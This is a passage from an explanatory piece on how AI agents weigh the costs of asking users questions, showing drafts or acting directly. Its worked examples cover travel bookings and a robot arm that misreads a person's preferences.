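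Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot could reason about its distance from a laptop but not from a person. It usually recognised that none of its hypotheses fitted. But when people started from a different position, some of their movements also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they were protecting the laptop. Similarly, if a traveller rejects a connection that has a long wait and requires a visa, an agent that knows about waits but not visas could wrongly conclude that the wait was the problem.

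An agent can also use the cost formulas without listing every possible constraint, because it can estimate *p* from past rejections. If users have rejected 15 of its last 100 bookings of a certain kind, *p* is at least about 15 percent for the next one, whatever the reasons. Constraints the agent may not have considered are a reason to prefer drafts to questions, at least when the user would recognise the problem, because the user can object to a draft without the agent having to name what might be wrong.

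### When the probabilities are guesses

REVOIR uses a language model's scores to weight its hypotheses. It roughly estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the leading hypothesis, so the estimate is low whenever the agent is confident, even if it is wrong.

Many decisions don't depend on precise figures. With a triggered preference and a $300 loss, a draft is the best choice whether *p* is 2 percent or 50 percent. When the costs are close, as in the $20 case, choosing the second-best option costs the user less than a dollar.

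The larger danger is overconfidence. Suppose the true chance of a broken constraint is 20 percent, but the agent estimates 1 percent. It calculates an expected cost of $3 for acting and $4.45 for showing a draft, so it books. The user's expected loss is then $60, instead of $13 with a draft. If the agent makes the opposite error, estimating 20 percent when the truth is 1 percent, it shows a draft and raises the user's expected loss by only $1.45. An agent that is unsure of its estimate should therefore assume a higher *p* when a mistake would be expensive.

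The costs of consulting the user are also guesses, and they vary. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, although the tenth is probably more annoying than the first. Wang and colleagues showed that when agents share one person's attention, the cost of a question also depends on which other agents are waiting. The value of an answer also changes during a task. Gulati and colleagues note that frameworks of this kind predicted this change but did not measure it.

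The formulas also treat the user's preferences as fixed. If the wording of a draft creates the user's objection, showing the draft has prevented no loss. But helping them work out what they want may be useful in itself. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the value of information from learning facts to refining one's own values, and finds that this can bring substantial benefits even in extreme conflict.

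### What a one-step calculation misses

REVOIR looks only one question or correction ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that this is short-sighted. Two questions can be valuable together even if neither is worth asking alone.

Suppose a traveller needs a transit visa only if she holds a certain passport and also has to collect a bag during the connection. Each condition has a 30 percent chance of being true, independently of the other. If she needs the visa and doesn't have it, she loses $300. A flight that avoids the problem costs $100 more. Learning only that she holds the passport raises her expected loss on the original flight to $90, which is still less than $100, so the agent would book it anyway. The same is true of learning only about the bag, so each question appears worthless on its own. But if the agent asks about the passport and then, only if she holds it, about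 the bag, it saves her a net $200 in the 9 percent of cases where both conditions are true. That is worth $18 on average, while the questions, at $2 each, cost $2.60 on average.

An agent could look further ahead, but simulating longer conversations takes more computation. REVOIR already used 10,600 to 21,500 tokens per conversation in the test with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2,600 for step-by-step reasoning. The agent could instead treat a short group of related questions as one, which would take less computation.

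A one-step calculation also leaves out the value of a correction on later trips. In the $20 case, acting cost $4 and a draft cost $4.60. Suppose the same constraint matters on the next trip, which the agent will book without consulting the user. Suppose also that she notices only half of the errors after a booking. If she misses one, such as an avoidable baggage fee, the agent will repeat it. Over the two trips, acting costs 4 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = $6, while a draft on the first trip costs 4.60 + 0.2 × 0.15 × 20 = $5.20, so the draft becomes the better choice after just one more trip.

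An agent that remembers corrections, as PAHF does, can include such savings if it estimates how many later trips each correction applies to.
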